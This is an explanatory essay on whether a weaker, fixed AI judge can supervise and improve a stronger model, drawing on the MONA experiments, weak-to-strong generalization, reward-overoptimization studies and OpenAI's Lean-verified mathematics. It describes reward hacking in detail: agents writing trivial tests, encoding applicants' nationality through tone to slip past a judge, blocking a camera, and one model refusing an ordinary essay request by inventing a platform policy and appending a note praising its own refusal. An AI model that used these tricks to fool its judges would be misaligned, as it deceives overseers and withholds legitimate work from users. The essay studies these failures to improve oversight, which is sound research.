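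Aaron Scher, another AI safety researcher, made a more modest objection to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI. Aschenbrenner had written that a paper takes months or years to produce and a couple of hours to assess. Scher accepts that evaluating alignment research is probably somewhat easier than doing it, but doubts that the difference is large enough to matter much for automating the work. He notes that psychologists built on unsound findings for years, and that alignment researchers took several months to decide that one widely read method was poor. He adds that recognising a bad paper is fairly easy, but telling an acceptable one from a great one is much harder. Aschenbrenner had himself conceded that GPT-3 could not have reliably caught GPT-4 doing something harmful, which matters more for weak judges.

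#### One hidden security hole

These positions lead to quite different expectations when a single flaw ruins the work. Suppose the strong coding model proposes a 2,000-line change that does everything the company asked for but leaves one security hole that could let an attacker in.

Leike does not claim that his principle covers this case, and he lists deliberately deceptive work as an exception. Another exception is judging code that nobody may run yet because it might contain a trojan. Rewriting such a program from scratch, he says, could be easier than finding the flaw. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), he described an experiment in which people had to spot faulty programs without running them. A model that pointed out possible bugs improved their accuracy on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike still expects a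 well-trained monitor to catch hidden sabotage if detecting it is easier than producing it, but he has in mind a monitor about the same size as the model it watches.

Wentworth's argument applies most naturally here. For each clean version of the change, a great many others contain a hole but look just as clean to a reader who doesn't know what to look for. Christiano would answer that a better reader, or the same reader with a week and some expert critics, would find many of those holes. That is a reasonable answer about human oversight, but it is less reassuring when the judge is weaker than the author and can't learn from what it misses.

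Christiano also argued that recognising a good encryption system is easier than designing one, even though people often misjudge such systems. A participant replied that designing AES, a very widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had already spent learning what attacks a good cipher must resist, and that nobody has yet proved it secure. If so, judging ciphers is easy only for people with knowledge that took much effort to acquire, and a weaker judge may not have it.

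Scher's doubt about the size of the advantage is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the judge catches 90% of security holes, and its misses are independent. If the strong model proposes 50 changes with a hole in each, the chance that at least one gets through is about 99.5%. The same judge would be very useful for sorting ideas for experiments, where accepting a bad idea wastes a few days. Scher similarly concedes that a somewhat poor training signal may do little harm if many lines of research run in parallel and none is critical to safety.

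### Proofs that a computer can check

One wrong step can also ruin a mathematical proof, but a simple computer program can judge whether a proof is valid. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, the author has to spell out every step so that a checker can test it against fixed rules. The checker has no method for finding proofs, yet it almost never accepts an invalid step. This is as clear a case as any of judging taking less skill than producing. A model can become far better at mathematics without the checker becoming more likely to accept an invalid proof.

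The author does the extra work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said the model spent about 88 hours on the solution and another 17 writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

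On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from roughly 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI said some of the results without a Lean version could contain issues. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

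Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them. One sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding the errors, while Infobae credits outside experts.

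The manuscripts without a Lean version need highly skilled readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI had made the same point about an earlier set of research-level proofs in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), writing that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". The model needed the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking for an average result. An expert could easily need longer than that to check an informal proof in a specialised field, so judging may not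 even be quicker than producing.

A Lean proof doesn't remove the need for expertise either, because the checker confirms only that the formal statement follows from the rules. Someone still has to decide whether that statement matches what the author claims to have proved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In that case the mismatch is probably harmless, but finding it took a team of mathematicians. Lean also can't check originality. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI had announced in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing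 them.

The mismatch may be more serious for a later result. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code proves existence only in a weak sense, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. According to his *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists who assessed the work for release mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the prose claims. Comparing a formal statement with a claim is far less work than reading the accompanying 1,147-page manuscript, but it requires knowledge of the field. A weaker model without that knowledge could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

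## Is the gain lost when the judge is fixed and has to be convinced?

The commenter who doubted Lee's proposal put the objection about capability into one sentence. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be:

1. Reinforcement learning makes a model more capable by training it towards actions that an evaluator rates as good, because rating an action is often easier than finding one.
2. In Lee's arrangement with a fixed judge, the weaker model acts, and nobody trains it.
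3. The strong model does train, but only to convince the weaker one.
4. So the arrangement probably misses the gain.

Training only the strong model leaves the weaker model's actions untrained only if the weaker model makes its own choices. If it installs the strong model's code exactly as written, the strong model has in effect chosen the action.

The claim about convincing is harder to assess. The commenter described reinforcement learning as getting a model to produce actions that "are evaluated to be good". A judge that finds a proposal convincing has evaluated it as good, so rewarding the model for convincing the judge is already the kind of reward that is supposed to produce the gain. Lee's scheme differs from plain approval in that the judge rates an action together with the strong model's argument for it, rather than the action alone. A clever argument can raise the rating of a bad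 action, but a bad action can also be rated highly because it looks good on its own. For example, a chatbot can earn approval just by agreeing with the user.

The objection therefore holds only if the proposals a fixed judge finds convincing are not much better than what the judge would have done alone. That is probably true of some tasks and false of others. A reader of Farquhar and colleagues' post described three possible results of training a model on an AI overseer's approval instead of letting the overseer choose each step itself. The model might learn to pick the steps the overseer would have picked, steps that look impressive but achieve nothing, or useful steps that the overseer would not have thought of.

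One of the MONA researchers replied that their two experiments with language models looked like the last of these, because the ground-truth scores rose during training. This is only weak evidence of amplification. The researcher added that some of the feedback, such as whether the code passed its tests, didn't come from an AI overseer. In the coding experiment, the team had also told the agent, but not the overseer, to program badly, so the overseer was the stronger of the two.

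### Why a fixed judge ends up only approving

The argument that Lee's arrangement turns into MONA starts from the fact that a fixed judge is predictable. Suppose the strong coding model proposes a change, and the judge asks whether it still works on an empty file. The strong model points to the line that handles this case, and the judge accepts the change after renaming a function. Because the judge's weights stay the same, it will tend to ask the same question and make the same renaming when it sees similar proposals. Over many rounds, the strong model can learn to explain in advance how the code handles an empty file and to use the name the judge would choose, which leaves the judge nothing to ask or change.

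The same goes for longer exchanges. For any exchange that ends in acceptance, the strong model could have submitted the final version at the start, along with all the answers it gave. If the judge rates that submission at least as highly, training gives the strong model no incentive to hold anything back. The process is then just approval training, with whatever gain that has.

This seems right about where long training leads, but it depends on three conditions that the comment thread didn't discuss. First, the strong model must be able to predict the questions. If the judge draws a few checks at random from a very long list, the strong model can't prepare an answer to each one, and the surest preparation is to write code that passes them all. Second, the judge must not have relevant information that the strong model lacks, such as confidential customer data, because then the strong model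 can't anticipate the judge's changes. Third, the reward must drop when the judge needs to change something. Lee's rule rewards advice that the weaker model likes, but a weaker model could like a proposal very much and still rewrite a third of it, which would give the strong model no reason to learn the rewrites.

Where these conditions hold, having to convince a fixed judge doesn't by itself remove the gain, as the participant who made the equivalence argument said. But the gain is then limited by what the model can learn from the judge's approval, as the objector said. The same limit applies to MONA with a fixed overseer.

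### The cost of deploying only the smaller model

The objector also saw a drawback in Lee's scheme letting only the smaller model act. Lee answers that the smaller model can carry out the strong model's proposals unaltered. This is mostly right if the proposals are complete, though the judge needs extra time to read them.

MONA needs its overseer only during training, when evaluation can take much longer than would be practical in real time, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. Lee's arrangement needs the judge at every step while the system is in use. A judge a tenth the size of the strong model might add roughly a tenth to the computing cost.

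Some of the gain is lost if the strong model gives only general advice and leaves the weaker one to carry it out. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which have to be right. If the weaker model gets each step right 95% of the time and the strong model 99%, the weaker model finishes the task about 36% of the time and the strong model about 82%. Better advice can close this gap only by spelling out the steps in more detail, until the weaker model is just passing them on.

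In return for the extra overhead, a model that people have some reason to trust reviews each step before it takes effect. A developer using MONA could get the same protection by keeping the overseer running after training. So when the proposals are complete, the main difference between the schemes in deployment is whether the developer keeps running a judge.

### What accept-or-refuse training converges to

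Suppose a fixed judge either accepts or refuses each output and always gives the same output the same verdict. Let r(y) be 1 if it accepts output y and 0 if it refuses, and let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gives y before training. In an idealised form of training, each update multiplies the probability of every accepted output by the same factor, e^η, and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. After *n* updates,

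πₙ(y) = π₀(y) × e^(nηr(y)) / Zₙ

where Zₙ does the rescaling and η sets the size of each update. As *n* grows, the refused outputs die out. The accepted ones all grow by the same factor, so if one accepted output was three times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards. In the limit,

π(y) = π₀(y) / (original chance of acceptance), if the judge accepts y
π(y) = 0, if it refuses y

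After training, the model writes only outputs the judge accepts, in the same relative proportions as before. This multiplies the odds that its answer is right by t/f, but only once. With the earlier judge, which accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, accuracy rises from 5% to 32% and stays there. In a second round, the judge accepts everything the model writes, so every reward equals the group average and the model stops learning.

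Actual training won't follow this formula exactly. An algorithm like GRPO can reinforce only the outputs it samples, so accepted outputs that are already common tend to become more likely relative to rare ones. The share of right answers may drift above or below 32%, and the model may settle on a single answer, but the reward doesn't favour right answers over wrong ones that the judge also accepts.

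A judge that gives scores instead of verdicts provides more information. With the score in place of r(y), the same formula makes the highest-scoring outputs gradually replace the rest, as if the judge kept raising its standard. At first this may help a lot, since a strict judge can filter well even if it rejects many right answers. But if training continues for long enough, the result depends on whether the few outputs with the highest scores are right, and a weak judge may give those scores to wrong answers.

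#### Learning that carries over to new problems

The formula also treats each problem separately, while a neural network carries over what it learns from one problem to the next. Suppose training on accepted answers improves the model across the whole subject, so that before any filtering it gets 10% of a new set of problems right instead of 5%. Filtering with the same judge then raises its accuracy on those problems to 50%. This carryover is probably the best reason to think a fixed judge can provide more than a single improvement by t/f.

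Skill at persuasion can carry over too. Suppose the model learns to present wrong answers so well that the judge accepts 60% of them instead of 10%. If 50 of 1,000 attempts are right, the judge now accepts 45 right answers and 570 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right falls from 32% to about 7%. Even if the judge accepted every right answer, the share would be only 8%. The judge's overall acceptance rate climbs from 14% to about 62%, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going very well.

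A judge's error rate can rise even when its weights are fixed. In this example, *f* has risen because it measures the judge's errors on the wrong answers it actually sees, and the strong model now writes more convincing ones.

### A good first step that the judge would waste

The filtering limit concerns complete answers. In tasks with several steps, a fixed judge may also undervalue a first step whose benefit depends on what comes later.

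Suppose the strong model has two options. Option A is a plain repair worth 5 points. Option B is a reorganisation that is worth nothing by itself but allows either of two sets of further edits. The obvious set, which the judge would choose if it were doing the work, is worth 2 points. The other set is worth 10, and the judge would never produce it but would rate it correctly if shown it.

A judge that scores B by imagining how it would continue from there gives B 2 points and chooses A. Farquhar and colleagues list this scoring method first of six, ordered roughly from safest to least safe, and also describe it as the most restrictive for the agent. If the strong model reached the reorganised program, it would propose the better edits and the judge would reward them, but the judge's low score for B trains the model never to get there.

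Their theorem about MONA and imitation describes the same situation. It assumes that an expert's approval of each step equals the total reward the expert would go on to get after it. A model trained perfectly with MONA on this approval then does at least as well as the expert from every situation. They call this a one-step improvement over the expert, and imitation a "0-step" improvement. In the example, the trained model would get 10 points in the reorganised program where the expert would get 2, but from the start of the task both choose A and get 5.

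Policy iteration would now evaluate the options again. The strong model can now find the better edits, so B is worth 10, and the next policy would choose it. A fixed judge that scores by its own play never makes this correction. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA produces an optimal policy if the approval comes from the values of an optimal player. So the 5 points are lost here because the judge's valuation is out of date, not because the horizon is short.

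This improvement can add up over a long task, since the trained model can pick a better action than the expert's at each of several hundred steps. But it can't choose an early action on the basis of later improvements that the judge doesn't expect.

#### Trusting the strong model to continue well

The judge could instead predict how useful B will be if the strong model continues from it. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right approach in many cases, since judging a plan is easier than coming up with it and carrying it out. The judge then has to estimate the probability *p* that the strong model will find the better edits. B is worth 10p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 5 when *p* is above 3/8.

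But the true value of *p* changes as the strong model improves, and a fixed judge's estimate of it may not. If that estimate is high enough for the judge to accept B from the start, the judge will approve many reorganisations that the strong model can't yet finish. A judge that starts with a low estimate will keep rejecting them even after the strong model has learned to finish them.

A developer could also make the steps longer, so that the strong model submits the reorganisation and the further edits together. The judge then sees the good edits and scores the combined work at 10. Lindner told Filan that the best trade-off is probably the largest step within which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't recover from. But longer steps give the judge more to check and leave more room for single-step hacks.

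### What arguments can recover, and what they can hide

Under Lee's scheme, the strong model can tell the judge what it plans to do after B. If it shows the judge the better edits, the judge recognises that they are worth 10 points and accepts the reorganisation. This recovers the gain without retraining the judge. MONA also permits this, and Farquhar and colleagues mention that an agent might invent a new strategy and explain to people why it would work. So having to convince a judge, which is the source of the loss according to the objection, can make up for part of it.

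It also gives the strong model more ways to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that single-step reward hacking can become more likely when an agent is allowed to explain its action before the overseer scores it. In the example, the strong model might describe edits that look worth 10 points but are worth nothing.

| How the judge values option B | Its score for B | Option chosen | Actual points |
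|---|---|---|---|
| By how it would continue itself | 2 | A | 5 |
| By a fresh evaluation of the strong model's play | 10 | B | 10 |
| By an argument that shows good edits | 10 | B | 10 |
| By an argument that shows worthless edits | 10 | B | 0 |

If a share *q* of the arguments that persuade the judge are sound, accepting them earns an average of 10*q* points and ignoring them earns 5, so the judge should accept them only if more than half are sound. If accepting a false argument loses 10 points because the edits do damage, more than three quarters must be sound. Training on persuasion alone does nothing to keep *q* above these thresholds.

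In the interview, Filan said that approval is dangerous when the overseer foresees a plan's payoff but misses the bad way in which the plan achieves it. An overseer that can't foresee the payoff won't approve the plan, and neither will one that sees both the payoff and how it comes about. One of his examples was an AI that sets up a corporate structure. The overseer correctly expects it to make large profits but doesn't realise that they will come from something sketchy. Lindner agreed with the analysis but thought such cases would be rare, since he found it hard to imagine an overseer who is very good at predicting the future but doesn't notice that the path there is bad. He accepted that a prediction market could be an exception.

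That expectation seems less safe when the strong model supplies the prediction. The model's argument can mention the profits and leave out where they come from. A judge that would otherwise have seen neither then has the partial knowledge that Filan described. The risk depends largely on what the judge can check. The argument adds fairly little risk if it includes the edits and the judge can recognise good ones. But if it only offers assurances that the reorganisation will help later, the judge is relying on the model it was supposed to constrain.

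### Go on an amateur's judgement

Filan proposed an experiment to measure how much of the gain survives. A developer would train a program like AlphaGo, but with approval from a fixed 5-dan amateur player, who is strong for an amateur but far below professional level, and see how much better than that player the program became. The approval for each move would come from the player's value function, which is their estimate of how good each position is. Filan suggested that an existing Go program of about that strength could stand in for the human.

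The theorem suggests that a perfectly trained program would always choose the move leading to the position the amateur rates highest. It would consider every legal move, including good ones that the amateur would recognise but never think of, so it should beat the amateur if the ratings are reasonably accurate. But it would also inherit the amateur's consistent errors in judging positions, and more training wouldn't correct them.

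AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol may not be the best example of a move beyond MONA's reach, though Farquhar and colleagues use it as one. Filan pointed out that Lee, who was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move, thought hard about it when he returned instead of dismissing it. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to make some sense of it once they saw it. Filan thought that a 5-dan amateur's value function would not rate the move highly, but that a top player's in March 2016 might have. Lindner added that a team of experts debating the move might have approved it.

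Filan's better examples are opening moves found by Go programs. These moves look bad to people until they play out the next ten moves or so, in a game that typically lasts about 200. This is the problem with option B over a longer sequence, because the first move looks poor if the judge imagines its own continuation. Filan suggested that giving the amateur some look-ahead might help. An argument that showed the ten moves could also help, as long as it included the opponent's best replies.

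Lindner accepted that a program trained this way would never learn some exceptionally good moves. He still thought it might reach a significantly superhuman level with a good reward signal, because people are much better at evaluating moves than at coming up with brilliant ones. That seems plausible if the judge is a panel of professionals with time to debate each move, but less plausible if it is one 5-dan amateur, whose ratings would have to be accurate enough to choose between moves that even professionals get wrong.

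Programs that learn by self-play don't have this ceiling because they keep updating their valuations. AlphaZero, a more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, always generated its practice games with the latest version of its network, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). After eight hours of training, it outperformed the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), a simpler program relearned its values as it played on a 9-by-9 Go board. Its "greedy" play, which follows those values without a tree search, improved steadily but remained weaker than a program that did search. Filan's program would play similarly but never update its values. Freezing the values partway through a self-play run would show how much of the improvement depends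 on relearning them.

#### The nearest experiments

Nobody appears to have published a run of Filan's experiment, although Lindner thought it would no longer be very hard with open-source versions of AlphaGo. The closest experiment is a much smaller one by Farquhar and colleagues, in which an agent on a small grid has to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. Approval for the agent's actions came from the value function of a fixed expert that did the task honestly. With accurate values, the agent learned to do the task as intended. When the researchers added random noise to the values, the agent needed to optimise over more steps to perform well, and with too many steps it learned to block the camera. But the expert already did the task as well as the researchers wanted, so the experiment couldn't show whether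 an agent can surpass the expert whose values it learns from.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced exact approval with a learned overseer, which scored each action by the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of cheating. In the best such run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is likely, since the run lasted 1,536 steps and the original experiment used about a million. The run therefore provides almost no evidence about how much a learned overseer reduces performance in the long run.

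Another Go experiment shows that success against a fixed network can be misleading. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. According to the project's web page *Human games*, the strongest version reliably beat KataGo at superhuman settings but lost convincingly to Tony Wang, a novice player on the research team. The program had found a particular weakness in KataGo without becoming good at Go in general. The match wasn't entirely fair to the program, which planned its moves as if Wang would play like a weakened KataGo.

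KataGo was the opponent in that experiment and didn't judge anything, so the comparison with a fixed judge is loose. Still, a program trained on an amateur's valuations could similarly learn to seek positions that the amateur overrates. The amateur's ratings would then rise without much improvement in the program's play. To detect this, the developer would have to test the program in full games against a variety of opponents, because the ratings don't contain those results.

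### Lee's three kinds of task

Lee answered the capability question by sorting tasks according to how hard it is to evaluate a good idea compared with having one. We can now make this answer more precise.

Lee was most hopeful about tasks where a good idea is obvious once someone proposes it. An untrained judge is enough for these tasks only if it still rejects wrong answers after a full training run that rewards the strong model for getting them accepted. Checking a formal proof meets this condition. The value of each step must also be clear when the strong model proposes it. A reorganisation that helps only through later edits may not qualify, even if each edit is easy to judge when it is made.

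In other tasks, ideas are hard to evaluate but even harder to produce, and much of alignment research may be like this. The flattery that Lee feared here is the case where *f* rises and accuracy falls from 32% to 7%. Early training could still be useful, because the judge filters well until the strong model learns the judge's weaknesses. But a developer would need some ground truth to know when to stop, because the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising whether accuracy is rising or falling.

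Lee's view that the weaker model is in effect working alone may be too optimistic when an idea is harder to evaluate than to produce. On the two-step task, the weaker model working alone would choose the plain repair and get 5 points. If a strong model were trained to persuade it, the weaker model might accept a worthless reorganisation and get 0.

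## What happens when a model is trained against a fixed judge?

Several research groups have trained a model on the scores of a judge with fixed weights, then measured the results by other means. None of these experiments matches Lee's arrangement exactly, but they bear on the objection. If satisfying a fixed judge removes the gains of reinforcement learning, true performance shouldn't improve. If the model learns to persuade instead of improving, the judge's score should rise while true performance stalls or falls.

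### MONA's three environments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments where a strategy of two or more steps could earn an undeserved reward. They gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards at each step, so the methods differed only in whether a later reward also counted towards earlier steps.

#### Writing tests, then code

In the coding environment, the agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it, and then wrote a program to pass those tests. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the judge was a fixed copy of the same model. The judge gave each test 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output correct, 0.3 points if only one of these held, and nothing otherwise. The score did not depend on whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed,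 minus a small penalty for length. To measure true performance, the researchers ran the programs on a separate set of good tests.

After about 500 training steps, the agent with ordinary training was cheating. On a sorting problem, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and ten identical tests whose input was already sorted. All ten tests were valid and correct, so the judge had no reason to mark them down. Later in training, the agent's programs returned a constant. This agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on the separate tests. The MONA agent sorted the list, and its performance improved steadily throughout training.

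The researchers confirmed that both agents tried such tricks while exploring. Under MONA, the agent's only reward for writing tests was the judge's score, so it gained nothing by making them easy. But MONA would not have stopped the agent from writing a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer, because that cheat takes only one step.

#### Deciding on loans

In the loan environment, the agent summarised an invented application for a $5,000 loan, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own summary. The agent and the judge were again copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The judge read the summary and subtracted up to 1 point if the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The agent earned 1 point if its decision matched the label in the data and lost 1 point if it didn't.

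The researchers had rigged the labels so that accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones was always marked correct. Decisions based on comparing income with expenses matched the labels only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision, while one that used it could average 1.

With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet its average penalty from the judge was below 0.002. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the agent claimed a very low debt-to-income ratio, but for an English applicant with identical finances, it warned that the tiny margin needed careful consideration. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, this agent's reward dropped sharply,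 while the MONA agent's reward stayed at about the highest level an agent can reach without using nationality.

The judge seems to have contributed very little to this result. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the judge's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They think this was because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. MONA's summaries probably stayed neutral because the reward for the decision never reached the summary-writing step.

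#### Pushing boxes past a camera

The camera gridworld from the comparison with Filan's Go experiment is the only one of the three environments with long sequences of actions. The agent's measured reward is 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole, minus 0.01 per step. The true reward, which the researchers use to judge success, is 1 point for the first box minus 1 for each further box. Ignoring the step penalty, an agent that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes earns a measured reward of 2 but a true reward of 0. An honest agent earns 1 on both.

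An agent given ordinary training learned to block the camera, but one trained with MONA, using the honest expert's values, did not. The researchers also applied MONA to an agent that always cheated, and it stopped cheating in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task with MONA. So MONA doesn't work merely by keeping an agent from discovering the cheat.

Another test removed the approval entirely. The agent then had to optimise over more steps to solve the task at all, but it cheated less than an agent with very noisy approval. A sufficiently noisy judge was therefore worse for safety than no judge, at least in this small environment.

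| Environment | Source of approval | Other source of reward | Measured reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash | Running the program on the agent's tests | Higher with ordinary training | Higher with MONA |
| Loans | Fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rigged labels | Higher with ordinary training | Only MONA's decisions ignored nationality |
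| Camera | Values of an honest expert | Boxes in the hole | Higher with ordinary training | Higher with MONA |

The researchers built one more environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one under either method, so the experiment was inconclusive.

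#### A fixed model that acts on a trained model's summary

In one variant of the loan experiment, which is close to Lee's arrangement, a frozen model read the trained agent's summary and made the decision. The approval the agent received for its summary depended on how that decision turned out. The agent quickly learned to use tone again, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality.

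Lee's rule would have rewarded the summary according to whether the frozen model rated it favorably, regardless of how the decision turned out. The experiment supports that part of the proposal, because rewarding results brought back the multi-step hack even though the acting model never changed. It also shows a risk of using fixed models, because the trained agent learned to influence one through details of wording that don't look like arguments.

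### Would the judge have done as well by acting alone?

The MONA researcher argued that the agents had found useful actions the overseer would not have thought of. The researcher was comparing each trained agent with the same agent before training. If the judge and agent are copies of one model, the untrained agent's score is roughly what the judge could achieve by acting itself.

That comparison is reasonable for the loans but not for the coding task, where the researchers told only the agent to program badly. They did so because Gemini 1.5 Flash already had so much coding practice that training would not otherwise have improved it. One researcher would bet that a powerful model without that practice would really improve, and also expected a weaker judge to be good enough, since it only has to decide whether individual tests are valid and correct. The published experiments test neither prediction.

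Most of the learning probably also came from feedback that an AI judge didn't provide. Programs were run so that working code could be rewarded, and the agent learned from labels which loans to grant. A weaker model that only reads proposals could not provide either kind of feedback.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can improve without credit for later rewards. To test directly whether approval can make a model better than its judge, researchers could have the judge choose every action itself, perhaps letting it undo steps that went wrong. They could then compare the judge's true performance with that of a model trained only on the judge's approval.

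### Strong models that surpass weak labels

A model can also surpass a weak supervisor without searching for outputs that the supervisor rates highly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, some of which were wrong. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels.

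They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

share recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model gets 90% after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A strong model that copied the weak one, including its mistakes, would recover none of it.

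On a large set of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged confident predictions typically raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. This is discouraging for training against a fixed judge, because predicting those preferences is closer to what the judge does than most of the other tasks are.

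Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to what the strong model has already learned. A model that can write complicated code probably has some representation of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels only need to get the model to use that representation, and the right rule may be easier for it to learn than the weak model's mistakes. The researchers contrast their approach, which doesn't require evaluation to be easier than generation, with methods that do.

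If most of the answers a fixed judge accepts are right, a similar effect could make the training carry over to new problems, which might raise accuracy above the limit of one round of filtering.

But the strong model in these experiments did not influence which examples the weak model labelled. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the outputs that the judge scores, and training favours any output that the judge scores too highly. We therefore can't infer from the success of weak labels what will happen over a long training run. Burns and colleagues took their results as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

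They also mention two ways their setup may be too easy. Future models may have learned a great deal about how people judge things, which could make human errors easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors were for GPT-4. GPT-4's original training data also contained many human-level answers, whereas a superhuman model would have few superhuman examples to draw on.

### The judge's score can rise while quality falls

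Gao, Schulman and Hilton established the usual way to study long training against an imperfect judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They treated one model as the gold standard and used its preferences to train other judges. They then trained a policy against those judges and scored it with the gold standard. The training judge's score kept rising, but the gold-standard score eventually began to fall.

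Random error alone would not normally cause such a fall. Suppose a judge's score J is the true quality Q plus an independent error E, and both are normally distributed. Then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

If the judge's errors vary as much as the quality of the answers, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores. Quality can fall only if the judge's errors are systematic or it occasionally overrates an answer enormously.

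People can make such errors too. Farquhar and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) as a demonstration of reward hacking in language models. The raters were people, since RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

#### Small judges that give a score immediately

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied Gao and colleagues' design to newer models and to open-ended requests that have no answer key. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers used these scores to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges.

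After finishing the judges, the researchers trained three chat models, including Llama-3.1-8B, on the judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps. During training, they tested the chat models on 1,000 new requests, and both the training judge and the reference judge scored the answers.

Some judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most models trained against these judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9, but according to the reference judge, all of them were reward hacking severely by the end. Larger judges delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak before it, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge, larger than any model it trained, didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't prevent it either.

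The peak is relevant to the objection about capability because the reference judge's scores rose before they fell. Training against a fixed judge can therefore produce some improvement, at least as measured by the reference judge, and a developer could keep that gain with an independent way to tell when to stop training.

#### Small judges that reason first

The other judges reasoned in writing before giving a score. The researchers trained them to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and then rewarded them for scores close to its own. This extra training mainly taught them to finish their answers in the right format.

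These judges seemed to solve the problem. When models trained against the ones with 4 or 8 billion parameters, the score from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose along with the training judge's. The reference score rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who used gpt-oss-120b as an independent check would have concluded that training was going very well.

The researchers then read more than 100 of the Llama model's answers and found the same strategy throughout. When one user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, for example, the model refused, claiming that the platform's policy forbade it to write essays. It added a line marking the end of its response, and then a note saying that the response had correctly refused the task. Finally, it invented a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

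The reference judge gave the refusal a 9. Its written reasoning repeated the claim that the policy didn't allow a 350-word essay and reported no adversarial content, even though its instructions told it to check for content designed to win a high score and to treat any such answer as very poor. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still missed it.

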